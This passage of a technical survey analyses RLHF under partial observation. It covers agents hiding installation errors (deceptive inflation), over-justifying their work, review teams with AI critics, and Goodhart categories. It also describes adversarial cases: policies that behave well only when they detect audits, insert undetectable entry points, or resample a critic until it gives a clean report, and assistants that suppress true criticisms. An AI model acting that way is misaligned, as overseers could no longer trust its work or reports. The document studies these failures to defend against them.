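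$$J_{\text{obs}}(\text{verbose}) = (5 - r)p - (1 - p)$$

A successful default installation looks exactly like stopping, and a failed one looks worse. Stopping therefore looks better than default logging by (1 − *p*)(1 + 5*d*), which is positive unless installation is certain to succeed. So RLHF never selects default logging, although it is actually the best policy whenever *p* is above one sixth.

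The choice is then between stopping and verbose logging. Stopping looks better when

$$d > \frac{p(6 - r) - 1}{5}$$

For *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 1, the threshold is 0.3.

| After installing Python | True return | Apparent return if *d* = 0.9 | Apparent return if *d* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Default logging | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With a trusting reviewer, the agent skips NumPy and gets credit for it. Both failures occur here because the reviewer overestimates stopping by 4.5 and underestimates default logging by 0.25. With a skeptical reviewer, the agent gives up half a point of true return to prove that it did the work. Telling the reviewer to be more trusting or more suspicious only replaces one failure with the other.

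Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds by training reward models on a simulated reviewer's choices, with a 50% chance of success and various values of *r* and the reviewer's belief. In the CUDA example, the learned behavior switched exactly where the formula predicted. The same was true in the NumPy example, except in four cases where the agent learned verbose logging although the formula predicted that it would stop.

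Sometimes a reviewer could not get the right policy from RLHF even by voting strategically. In another example, an agent can aim for any of three outcomes, and the best one looks the same to the reviewer as a mediocre one. Attempts at the best outcome occasionally produce the third, which looks different. If the reviewer ranks the shared appearance higher, the agent aims for the mediocre outcome, because it produces that appearance every time. If the reviewer ranks the third outcome higher, the agent aims for that instead.

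### Correcting for what the reviewer believes

Part of the problem is that RLHF assumes the reviewer saw everything. A developer who knew the reviewer's beliefs could build them into training, and then look for the true returns that would lead a person with those beliefs to make the choices they made. Theorem 5.2 describes how much this can recover. With unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the reviewer, a return function $\tilde{G}$ fits the choices if and only if

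$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

Here *c* is a constant and *G*′ is an adjustment to the returns. The adjustment must average to zero under the reviewer's belief for every observation, that is, it must lie in ker **B**. It must also lie in im **Γ**, which means it comes from assigning a reward to each state and adding up the rewards along a trajectory. Lang and colleagues call the set of these adjustments the ambiguity. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the choices determine the true returns up to a constant.

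In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same to the reviewer whether or not the agent would have hidden a failure. Suppose the reviewer considers the two possibilities equally likely. The true reward is 10 in both cases, but a reward of 20 with hiding and 0 without it also averages to 10, so the reviewer would make the same choices under either set of rewards. A model trained on the 20 and 0 rewards would hide errors, and no further comparisons would reveal the mistake.

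The NumPy example has no ambiguity, although here too a silent log has two possible explanations. The developer can work out the return from stopping after Python by using three other trajectories that the reviewer can always identify. The agent does nothing in the first, tries to install NumPy without Python and fails in the second, and installs Python but then fails to install NumPy in the third. Comparing the first two gives the penalty for a failure, and adding that penalty back to the third gives the return from stopping. The developer can then use the reviewer's value for a silent log to work out how much the reviewer values a successful installation. If the reviewer values a silent log at 0.5 more than stopping and gives success a 10% chance, success must be worth 5.

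Random noise in what a reviewer sees is often easier to undo than missing information. Lang and colleagues give an example with two outcomes worth −1 and 2, in which the reviewer sees the true outcome two thirds of the time. A reviewer who initially considers both equally likely values the two observations at 0 and 1. A developer who knows the error rate can recover the true difference of 3 from those values. The developer can't do this if both outcomes always look the same and nothing else distinguishes them.

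Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated cases, all with *r* = 1. They gave the learning method the simulated reviewer's exact choice probabilities and beliefs, trained a reward for each state, and then computed the best policy.

| Task and chance of success | Reviewer's belief after a silent log | Policy from ordinary RLHF | Policy with beliefs modeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors |
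| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Normal logging | Stop (optimal) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% successful installation | Stop | Default logging (optimal) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% successful installation | Verbose logging | Default logging (optimal) |

Ordinary RLHF failed in all four cases, but modeling the reviewer's beliefs gave the optimal policy in three. The ambiguity caused the remaining failure. The second CUDA case has the same kind of ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck. So the theory explains only the two NumPy successes.

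In all three successful cases, the better policy looks worse to the reviewer. For NumPy with a trusting reviewer, the apparent return falls from 4.5 to 1.75 while the true return rises from 0 to 2. A developer who judged the correction by the reviewer's approval would conclude it had failed.

The correction can also make the result worse. Suppose two options look identical and are both worth 0, while a third looks different and is worth 1. Ordinary RLHF correctly chooses the third. If the reviewer considers the identical options equally likely, returns of 5 and −5 for them fit the reviewer's choices just as well as 0 and 0. A method that inferred 5 and −5 would choose an option worth 0.

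A developer will never know the reviewer's beliefs exactly. Theorem 5.4 shows that small mistakes about them do little harm if there is no ambiguity. Let ρ be a limit on the error in the assumed belief matrix. If ρ is small enough, the error in the inferred returns satisfies

$$\|\tilde{G} - G\| \le \rho\, \|G\|\, Q(X, Y), \qquad Q(X, Y) = XY\,(12XY^2 + 1)$$

*Y* measures how strongly differences in return can affect the reviewer's valuations. *X* is large when some differences in return barely affect those valuations, and the bound is then very loose.

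In the NumPy example, if the reviewer gives a silent success a 10% chance and the developer assumes 13%, the developer infers that success is worth 0.5/0.13, or about 3.8, instead of 5. That is less than the 4 points for a verbose success, so training goes back to verbose logging. If the reviewer gives a silent success a 90% chance, overestimating that chance wouldn't change the choice, because even an assumed 100% gives a value of 4.5, which is still more than 4. So the developer's model of the reviewer's beliefs needs to be most accurate where the reviewer considers what actually happened unlikely.

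Beliefs are also hard to measure in practice, because they differ between people and nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling what people expect about the features they care about, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* develops a theory along these lines. Another option is to combine many quick reviews with a few slower ones in which the reviewer sees everything. The reviewer could also question the model about what they can't see, but getting reliable answers is itself an unsolved problem.

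### How far the results reach

Theorem 4.5 compares finished, optimal policies but doesn't indicate how much true return the trained policy loses. In the CUDA example, hiding errors lowers true return by (1 − *p*)*r* compared with normal logging. With *r* = 1, the loss is 0.5 if the installation succeeds half the time and 0.01 if it succeeds 99% of the time, but both cases count equally as deceptive inflation.

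The theorem also doesn't describe how a policy changes during training, or whether it reaches the optimum. Suppose the initial policy hides errors in one of every thousand attempts and otherwise logs normally, and hiding has an apparent advantage of one point, as in the first table. Under a KL penalty of weight λ, the optimal policy hides errors in 0.3% of attempts if λ = 1 and 96% if λ = 0.1. But a policy that never hides errors during training may not learn to do it.

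A reviewer can overestimate even the best policy, so overestimation alone doesn't show that a policy is bad. In an example adapted from Lang and colleagues, with numbers invented here, two actions lead to outcomes that look alike but are worth 10 and 8. The reviewer values both at 9. Attempts at the better outcome fail half the time and yield nothing when they fail, so the best policy is to aim for the outcome worth 8, and the reviewer overestimates that policy. A policy can also be better than it looks and still be far from the best available.

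The model of the reviewer is also simplified, since real people don't compute expected returns over every possible trajectory and their choices don't follow the formula exactly. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect real problems to be at least as bad. Their argument that RLHF recovers *G*<sub>obs</sub> also requires that the same events always produce the same observation. If observations are partly random, each choice probability is an average over several observations, and inverting the formula no longer gives a simple difference in *G*<sub>obs</sub>. They also leave out cases in which a model reports on its own work, and they consider only a single reviewer with no AI assistant.

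Lang and colleagues prove that the apparent and true returns are equal for any policy if the reviewer knows the policy and reasons ideally, but they call the assumption unrealistic. In the first CUDA table, for example, a reviewer who knew that the agent always hides errors would realize that a silent log means failure and value it at −5. The apparent return of hiding errors would then fall from 4.5 to its true value of 3.0, below the 3.5 for normal logging.

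Even then, only the average is certain to be correct. A reviewer who knows that a policy's programs are right 80% of the time, and sees nothing else, can value every program at 0.8. Their overestimates and underestimates cancel out, but they can't tell which programs are wrong. They also have to update their knowledge as training changes the policy. If the agent stopped hiding errors and began to leave out CUDA when it was unlikely to install, a reviewer who still took silence as proof of failure would value that decision at −5 instead of 1.

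## The partial-observation result applied to a person working with an AI assistant

Lang and colleagues analyze a single reviewer, but their result extends to a review team if we treat the team as one reviewer who sees both the output and the assistant's report on it. The extension below and its numerical examples are not from their paper.

### The team as a single reviewer

Let *O*(*s*) be what the person sees of a trajectory *s*, and let *A*(*s*) be the assistant's report on it. The trajectory's apparent return to the team is

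$$G_{\text{team}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s), A(s))\, G(s')$$

where *B* is now the person's belief after reading the report. This belief need not be sensible. The formula covers a person who checks every report, one who ignores them all and one who always defers to them.

The original proof requires that each trajectory have a single apparent return and that RLHF favor the policy with the highest average apparent return. Both conditions hold if the assistant always gives the same report on the same trajectory, as an unchanging, deterministic model does. A policy that looks best to the team but isn't best must then exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with an optimal policy that doesn't look best. If the developer retrains the assistant, the theorem applies to each version separately.

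Most language models write something slightly different each time, and the theorem can then fail. Suppose one program is harmless and worth 0, and the team always values it at 0. Another program deletes the user's files and is worth −9. The critic notices the deletion in one reading out of five, and the team then values the program at −9. Otherwise the team values it at 1. The destructive program's average apparent return is −1, so it looks worse than the harmless one. But a comparison records only which program won, not by how much, and the destructive program wins about 58% of the time. A reward model trained on these comparisons will give the destructive program the higher score.

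Choosing the destructive program is not deceptive inflation relative to choosing the harmless one, because it looks worse on average. It is also not overjustification, because the team underestimates neither program. The developer could make the critic deterministic, but then the critic would either always catch the deletion in this program or always miss it.

A different problem arises when an output's wording sways the assistant's report. Lang and colleagues exclude cases where the model directly influences what the reviewer observes, such as an AI system that manages someone's savings and assures them that the savings are growing when they aren't. Counting the output's text as part of the state makes the theorem apply again, because the report is then a fixed function of the trajectory. But the developer still isn't protected, since two programs with the same flaw can now have different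 apparent returns, and training favors whichever wording leads to the milder report.

### An assistant that flags suppressed errors

Suppose the reviewer in the CUDA example, who couldn't tell a hidden failure from a decision to stop, now has an assistant that reads the agent's commands and always flags suppressed errors. If the reviewer believes the assistant's reports, the team can tell all the outcomes apart, and every apparent return equals the true one. The table uses the same numbers as before, with a penalty of *r* = 1 for hiding a failure. Without an assistant, the reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log means a hidden failure in the first case and a 90% chance in the second.

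| After installing the drivers | 50% chance of success: apparent return alone | With assistant | 10% chance of success: apparent return alone | With assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA with errors hidden | 4.5 | 3.0 | −2.9 | −3.4 |
| Stop | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 | 1.0 |

In the first case, the assistant removes the incentive to hide errors. In the second, it also removes the incentive to attempt a hopeless installation just to show that nothing is hidden. RLHF now favors the best policy in both cases.

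A less reliable assistant may still be enough. Suppose it flags a hidden failure with probability *q*, and let *h* be the probability the person gives to a hidden failure when neither the log nor the assistant mentions one. If training follows the average apparent return, hiding errors still looks better than logging them when

$$(1 - q)\,\big[5 - h(5 + r)\big] > q\,r$$

With *h* = 0.5 and *r* = 1, the assistant has to catch more than two thirds of hidden failures. This threshold rises as the person relies more on the assistant, reaching five sixths if they take its silence as proof that nothing is hidden.

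This calculation assumes that the assistant's misses are random. Suppose instead that the assistant always recognizes nine of ten ways to suppress errors and never recognizes the tenth. In a test that uses all ten equally often, the assistant catches 90% of hidden failures, well above either threshold. But the tenth still has an apparent return of 4.5 if *h* = 0.5, and training will favor it if the policy ever tries it.

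Some faults don't show up in anything the team sees. Suppose the agent can download CUDA from an unofficial source. This raises the chance of success from 50% to 90% but leaves the computer open to tampered updates, which lowers the true return by 8. The only record of the source is in a settings file that neither the person nor the assistant reads. The unofficial installation therefore has an apparent return of 9.5 but a true return of 1.5, compared with 3.5 for an installation from the official source.

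Suspecting this fault doesn't help, because the team can't penalize it without equally penalizing installations that don't have it. If the person gives every attempted installation a 50% chance of having the fault, the apparent return of both sources falls by 4. The official source drops to −0.5, below the 1.0 for stopping, while the unofficial source still looks best at 5.5.

### Work done to satisfy the assistant

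An assistant can also lead an agent to spend effort on evidence nobody needs. In the NumPy example, the agent had a reason to skip the installation because the reviewer was 90% sure that a silent log meant success. Suppose an assistant now reads the log and, whenever the log is silent, accurately reports that it can't confirm the installation. If that report lowers the reviewer's confidence to 10%, training favors verbose logging, which produces a confirmation that the reviewer would rather not have to read.

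This is overjustification, since a silent successful installation would have been better. It is still better than skipping the installation, with a true return of 1.5 instead of 0, out of a possible 2.0. The loss grows with the penalty for producing the evidence. At 10% confidence, training favors producing it as long as the penalty is less than 3 points per successful installation, and at 3 points the true return is only 0.5.

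The developer could avoid this by having the assistant look for the evidence itself. If the assistant tries to load NumPy and reports the result, the team can tell a silent success from a skipped installation, and default logging, the best option, also looks best to them. In code review, a critic that runs a program's tests puts less pressure on the policy than one that objects whenever the program lacks a long justification.

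### Missing information and missing understanding

Giving the team more to observe can help with the unofficial source, which the team could discover by opening the settings file. It doesn't help when the team can see the whole program but fails to recognize a security hole. The original theorem covers missing information, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the framework to cases where people don't fully understand what they observe.

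They replace beliefs about whole trajectories with beliefs about features, which are the properties a person cares about. Let $\lambda_\omega(s)$ be how strongly feature ω is really present in *s*, $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ how strongly the person believes it is present after observing *o*, and $R_\omega$ how much they value it. The true return and the person's feedback are then

$$G(s) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(s)\, R_\omega, \qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega$$

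Even if the person sees everything, ε can differ from λ. A human belief model consists of the set of features, their true strengths, their believed strengths, and any limits the developer can place on the values *R*.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, code has four relevant features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. A person reviews four programs in full. One of them is valid but has a vulnerability the person doesn't notice. If validity is worth 1 and a vulnerability −5 (illustrative numbers, not from the example), the person values this program at 1 instead of −4. Since they don't believe any of the four programs has a vulnerability, their feedback would be the same whatever value they placed on vulnerabilities. A learning method that fits the feedback perfectly could therefore reward vulnerabilities.

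The problem disappears if the person also reviews a similar program and does notice its vulnerability. They value that program at −4. A developer who knows their beliefs can work out from this that a vulnerability lowers a program's value by 5, and can then correct the value of the program the person misjudged. In general, feedback determines the true return if the true features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the features the person believes to be present in various observations. Lang and Forré call such a belief model complete.

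A review team's feedback can be informative about a kind of error even if the team misses many instances of it. If a critic points out the symbolic-link hole in short programs but not in long ones, the verdicts on short programs still show how much the person minds it. If the team never recognizes the hole, its verdicts contain no information about it, and modeling the team's beliefs cannot recover any.

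### Modeling the team's beliefs without knowing them exactly

No developer has a full list of the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré ask when a different belief model can replace the true one. A model covers the true model if, for every set of values the true model allows, it includes a set that gives the same return for every trajectory and the same feedback for every observation. If the covering model is also complete, any values in it that fit the feedback give the correct return. A broader model is more likely to cover the true one but may leave more ambiguity.

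The paper illustrates this result with a hand and a button in a two-by-two grid. The person sees the grid from below, so they can tell which column the hand is in but not which row. They think only about where the hand is relative to the button. The developer's model treats every pair of positions separately, but assumes that rotated or mirrored versions of the same situation deserve the same reward. This model covers the person's model and is complete, meaning that the feedback determines the return. Without the symmetry assumption, it still covers the person's model but is no longer complete.

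Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of a capable AI model as the features. The developer would fit a linear reward to representations of what the person believes they saw, then apply it to representations of what actually happened. If the person's only problem is missing information, the developer need only change ordinary RLHF by showing the reward model just what the person saw while it learns from their verdicts. For a team, what the person saw would include the assistant's report.

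If the person doesn't understand what they see, the representations also have to reproduce the person's mistakes. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and don't test it. Reproducing a human-AI team's mistakes is even harder, because the developer has to predict how the person combines their own judgment with the assistant's. That can change with practice, as it did for the raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study.

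The proposal also assumes that the AI model recognizes the faults the person misses. If it does, the developer could instead use it as the assistant. Modeling the person's beliefs helps most when a model represents a fault internally but doesn't report it, or when the person doesn't believe the report. Lang and Forré's appendix considers assistance only in an ideal form, which gives the person a complete understanding of each trajectory and leaves no ambiguity.

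### Describing a stronger evaluator to the model

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try a simpler approach in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator behind the feedback, including how reliable or biased that evaluator is. In deployment, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any the model encountered in training. They hope the model has learned how its behavior should depend on the evaluator and can extend that pattern to the better evaluator.

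Their first experiment used news-style writing on political topics. They generated 3,240 pairs of prompts, with a response to each prompt written from one of four editorial positions, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these responses with correct labels, shuffled labels or no labels, and tested each version on 1,350 new pairs using the label "UNBIASED". An AI judge measured how evenly each model treated opposing requests.

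| Training | Even-handed responses | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluator labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| No labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| No fine-tuning | 82.0% | 8.7% |

The labels therefore restored a little under half of the even-handedness that training on slanted articles had removed. Harris and colleagues treat this result as directional because the judge and the model that wrote the training articles were both Claude models, so the judge may have favored familiar writing.

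In the second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned a "suggestibility" score *s*, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and was described in the label. In deployment, the label described an evaluator with no suggestibility. Averaged over nine runs, the false-positive rate was 21.6% and accuracy was 73.8% with correct labels, compared with 47.9% and 51.5% without labels, and 47.6% and 48.4% with shuffled labels. The method was unreliable, as three of the nine runs failed to overcome the model's original tendency to agree.

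The reward in this experiment made the task easier than it may appear. Whenever *s* was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned a higher reward than accepting it, so about half of the training examples rewarded honesty, and the labels identified which ones. Without labels, honesty and agreement earned the same average reward. In the political experiment, the slants were on both sides of neutral. In both experiments, the model could learn from the training data what changes when the evaluator changes.

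If every evaluator in the training data has the joint blind spot, the data contain no such contrast. The method looks more promising where the quality of review varies in a known way. A developer could label some verdicts as coming from a person alone, others from a person with a critic, and a few from experts who had access to every file. The developer would then deploy the model with a description of a reviewer who misses nothing. If the experts rejected programs with the symbolic-link hole and the other reviewers approved them, the labels would give the model a pattern to extend. Harris and colleagues tested only short, single-turn tasks, so it is unclear whether this would work for software agents.

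### Which Goodhart effect is deceptive inflation?

Manheim and Garrabrant's categories describe how optimization breaks the link between a proxy and a goal. Deceptive inflation is a result that more than one mechanism can produce, so each category could explain it.

| Category | Reason to place deceptive inflation here | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for apparent return also selects for a large gap between apparent and true return | The gap is the same every time the team sees the same thing, so more verdicts don't average it out |
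| Extremal | Training changes how often a silent log hides a failure, so a relation that held for the initial policy no longer holds | The logs themselves can be completely ordinary |
| Causal | Suppressing errors produces the clean log that used to accompany success, without the success | The reviewer's belief may never have matched a real correlation |
| Adversarial | The policy earns reward from the reviewer's false belief | The policy needs no goal of its own and no knowledge of the reviewer |

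Causal Goodhart fits the CUDA example best because the agent raises its score by changing the log, without improving the installation. Suppose half of the initial policy's silent logs hide a failure, so the reviewer's 50% suspicion is accurate. If the agent then suppresses the errors from a failed installation, its apparent return rises from −4 to −2 while its true return falls from −4 to −5. As training makes this suppression more common, the reviewer's suspicion also becomes too low, which resembles a change in regime. But a test with known hidden failures would have exposed the problem before training began.

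The unofficial source fits less well. It does make installation more likely to succeed, which is part of what the developer wants, but the team's score leaves out a downside. Overjustification fits the standard list even less well. In the NumPy example, the team values verbose logging at exactly its true return, so the proxy matches the goal for that policy. The loss occurs because the team undervalues a better alternative. Causal Goodhart is again the closest match, because the extra output raises the score without improving the installation.

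None of this requires intent. Best-of-*n* selection would also favor hidden errors if the team rated them highly, even though it leaves the model unchanged. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a policy starts in a good or bad state by chance, and RLHF favors hiding bad luck or giving up some true reward to reveal good luck. Suppressing the same error would be adversarial Goodhart if the policy had goals of its own and hid the error because it expected the reviewer to trust a log that showed no errors. The log would look the same in either case, so a developer would need other evidence to tell whether the policy hid the error deliberately.

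## Adversarial Goodhart: when the model or the assistant works against the reviewer

Training on verdicts can teach an agent to hide failed installations even if the agent has no goal of its own. In adversarial Goodhart, the agent has a goal that differs from the developer's. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, the agent may have this goal independently of the developer, or the developer may create it by rewarding the agent for a high score. The developer can change the reward but may not know about an independent goal.

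### Exploiting a known score

Manheim and Garrabrant's model of an agent with an independent goal is named after Campbell's law, the observation that people corrupt the indicators used to judge them. It has two equations:

$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X$$

The regulator (here, the developer) selects on a metric $M_R$, which is its goal $G_R$ plus an error $X$. The agent knows this metric and selects on its own metric $M_A$, which is its goal $G_A$ multiplied by the same error. If $X$ averages zero and is independent of $G_A$, then $M_A$ and $G_A$ are uncorrelated across all cases. But when the regulator keeps only cases with a high $M_R$, most of them have a positive $X$, and among those $M_A$ is correlated with $G_A$, so the regulator's selection serves the agent's goal.

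In an invented example, a model that aims to get a secret entry point into the developer's software writes 100 programs. Their quality has a standard deviation of 1 point. Half are in a style the team overrates by 1 point, and half in a style it underrates by 1 point. If the team keeps the 50 highest-scoring programs, about 42 of them will be in the overrated style.

Suppose the model hides an entry point in each of ten programs, where the team can't detect it. If it picked the programs at random, about 10% of the programs the team keeps would have one. If it picked only programs in the overrated style, about 17% would, or nearly 20% if the team kept only the top ten. Stricter selection makes the outcome worse even though the model hasn't raised any program's score.

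### Goals that the reward creates

The other subtypes are called cobra effects, after a story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's goal after such an incentive as

$$G_{A_R} = G_{A_0} + M_R$$

where $G_{A_0}$ is its original goal. In a normal cobra effect, the agent finds something that affects the score but that the regulator never saw vary, and changes it. Suppressed error messages could play this role in a review team. If the initial policy always logs its errors, the developer has no reason to ask what a silent log means until training makes silence pay. This is causal Goodhart brought about by the agent.

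In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects among outputs it could already produce, which worsens regressional Goodhart or leads to extremal Goodhart. Suppose a critic has a 25% chance of giving a flawed program a clean report. An agent that runs the critic on ten flawed versions before submitting has a 94% chance of getting at least one clean report. If the person sees only the version that passed, the report provides almost no evidence that the program is correct.

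### Does a policy under training count as an adversary?

The cobra formula doesn't require the agent to start with a goal. With $G_{A_0} = 0$, the score is the agent's only goal, and any policy trained on verdicts fits the formula. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) also defines adversarial Goodhart broadly, as an optimizer actively exploiting the gap between proxy and goal. In its example, the adversary is the training signal itself, because RLHF has made a model so agreeable that it goes along with ambiguous requests when it should push back. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) likewise treats the gap as a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends.

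This reading is too broad because it covers almost everything, even best-of-*n* selection, which involves no agent. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* doesn't apply its own definition that widely. Among the ways coding agents cheat, it classes reading the checker's source code to find the expected answers as adversarial, but faking output as extremal.

A narrower reading requires the model to represent its reviewers in some way and act on that representation. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of adversarial misalignment, their term for the case where the agent has its own goal, suggests this reading, because the agent applies its pressure knowing that the regulator will select on the metric. Gao and colleagues evidently meant something similar in 2022, when they set this mode aside because their models were too weak for adversarial strategies. They warned that their curves might stop holding,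 perhaps abruptly, once models were strong enough.

That reason for setting adversarial Goodhart aside is out of date. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, found that OpenAI agents involved in a security incident seemed motivated mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary of the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

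A model that acts on beliefs about its scorer fits the narrower reading. It doesn't need a lasting goal opposed to the developer's, since a reward for passing the test would create an aim to pass. The scorer in that case was a program, so we can't infer from the finding how often models reason the same way about a person and a critic.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a progression from one reading to the other. Less capable policies exploit surface features such as length. Later, a policy recognizes the evaluator as something it can manipulate, and the survey places concealed errors and exploited blind spots at this stage. But the simple installation agent learned to conceal errors without recognizing that it could manipulate the evaluator.

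### When making review harder pays

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) distinguishes regimes by what the agent does to the review. In what the paper calls the Goodhart regime, the review stays the same and the agent shifts effort from qualities the team doesn't check to qualities it does.

Suppose security and functionality matter equally to the developer, but the team checks only functionality. Wang and Huang assume that the agent has partly absorbed the developer's real goal and responds to both that goal and the reward. If the reward accounts for 80% of the agent's motivation and gives functionality the correct weight, functionality keeps a weight of 1 while the weight of security falls to 0.2. If each quality also grows with the square root of the effort spent on it (an assumption added here), security gets about 4% of the effort instead of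 50%.

In the Campbell regime, the agent puts some of its effort into making its outputs harder to evaluate. Wang and Huang conjecture that this starts above some threshold of capability. Work on the task raises the expected score a lot at first, but the returns diminish, and eventually another hour improving the program raises the score less than an hour making the program hard to check. Beyond that point, a more capable model could leave the developer worse off.

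They haven't proved this, and the argument assumes that agents can degrade the evaluation on purpose. They also suggest that capable agents' outputs become harder to evaluate anyway, because they are more complex. So if a team catches fewer errors as the policy improves, the cause may be long, intricate programs rather than an adversary.

### Deception with and without intent

Definitions of deception reflect the same disagreement. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define it as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. An AI system can meet this definition without literally having beliefs or goals. Scattered mistakes don't qualify, because the system must show a regular pattern of behavior that leads people to false beliefs, and the pattern must come from optimizing for something other than the truth, such as winning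 a game or pleasing a user.

Lang and colleagues base the term deceptive inflation on this definition, so it applies even to a policy that has never modeled its reviewer. A later survey, also called *AI Deception* (2025), does not require intent either, but adds that the false belief must lead the receiver to do something that benefits the system. Approval would count as such a benefit for a model trained on reviewers' verdicts.

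*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) defines deception as requiring intent. An agent deceives someone about a claim if it intentionally causes their decision, they falsely believe the claim, and the agent doesn't believe it. The paper defines intent by behavior rather than inner experience. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be content to act differently if that outcome were guaranteed anyway.

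They illustrate this with a war game. A defender is strong 90% of the time, and an opponent wants to attack only if the defender is weak. The defender gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for acting according to its strength, which means retreating if it is weak. Since the opponent attacks only defenders who retreat, a weak defender gets 2 points for standing its ground and 1 for retreating. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak defender would retreat and get 3 points. The bluff is therefore intentional, because the weak defender stands its ground only to prevent an attack.

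Whether the installation agent passes this test depends on what we treat as the agent. If the agent includes the training process, the deception is intentional, because guaranteed approval would have removed the reward for hiding errors, and an initial policy that logged normally would have kept doing so. If the agent is only the finished policy, the answer depends on whether that policy would log normally on learning that approval was certain. It could if it hides errors because of how the reviewer will react, but not if hiding them is a fixed habit.

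In a review team, the developer can test whether the policy uses information about its reviewer by keeping the task the same, varying the description of the reviewer, and checking whether the errors change. If they do, the policy is using such information. If the errors stay the same, the policy may have no such information, or it may not treat the description as true.

Sahbane and colleagues also tried two ways of preventing deception, one of which removes the agent's ability to influence the other player during training. This worked in the war game, but the agent learned nothing in a second game, where influencing the other player was the only way to earn reward. A policy trained only on verdicts is in the same position, because all its reward comes through the reviewer.

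Their other method, shielding, rejects any new policy that a check finds deceptive and keeps the last safe one. This worked in both games, but the check has to determine, for every possible situation, whether the other player's belief is false. Nobody on a review team can do that for errors in the joint blind spot.

### What an adversary adds

Ordinary training can reward only what the policy happens to try. If the initial policy writes a certain hidden flaw once in a million programs, a training run that samples 100,000 programs has about a 10% chance of including it. A policy that can work out what the critic checks doesn't have to find the flaw by chance. Manheim's follow-up post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, describes an opponent that selects the cases where its victim's model of the situation works worst, and compares it to a chess engine choosing the openings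 in which the other player is weakest.

An adversary can also respond when the developer improves the team. Suppose one critic misses all of a policy's hidden errors, and a replacement critic catches 70% of them at first. Errors that came from ordinary training won't change until the policy is trained further, which gives the developer time to find them. But a policy that can tell which critic is reading may switch to errors the new critic misses without any retraining.

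Audits become less reliable if a policy behaves differently when it detects one. For example, a policy might make hidden errors in 5% of its routine programs but detect 90% of audits and make none in those. The audited error rate is then 0.5%, and experts who examine 300 programs have a 22% chance of finding no errors and wrongly concluding that the error rate is below about 1%. The developer can avoid this by choosing which routine programs to audit after the policy has written them, so there is no sign of an audit for it to detect.

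But different behavior under testing doesn't prove that a model represents its testers. Park and colleagues cite a digital evolution experiment in which agents came to play dead during a safety test meant to eliminate fast-replicating variants. Selection can produce that result by removing every variant that doesn't play dead. A policy that recognized a kind of test it never encountered in training would be stronger evidence that it represents its testers.

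### The assistant as a second adversary

An assistant can also work against the reviewer if the developer rewards it for being persuasive. The reviewer's opinion of the critique then becomes the assistant's score, which creates another cobra effect at the level of the assistant.

Suppose the assistant earns 1 point for each criticism the person accepts and loses 1 for each the person rejects. If it detects a real but obscure flaw, and the person would accept the criticism only 30% of the time, reporting the flaw has an expected reward of −0.4, so training favors silence. If the person would accept a criticism of an imaginary flaw 60% of the time, making it has an expected reward of 0.2, so training favors making it. The team then misses real errors that the assistant detected but didn't report.

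Rewarding the assistant for finding flaws that the developer planted removes this incentive, because the score no longer depends on what the person finds convincing. But it does so only for the kinds of flaw the developer thought to plant.

An assistant can mislead a reviewer without stating anything false. Manheim's post includes a category for feeding a victim filtered or fabricated evidence, such as by discouraging dissatisfied customers from leaving reviews. Suppose 20% of programs are flawed, each flawed program fails exactly one of six checks, and the assistant reports five passes. A reviewer who assumes the assistant picked the five checks at random should lower their estimated chance that the program is flawed from 20% to 4%. But if the assistant always leaves out a failed check, the five passes carry no information and the estimate should stay at 20%.

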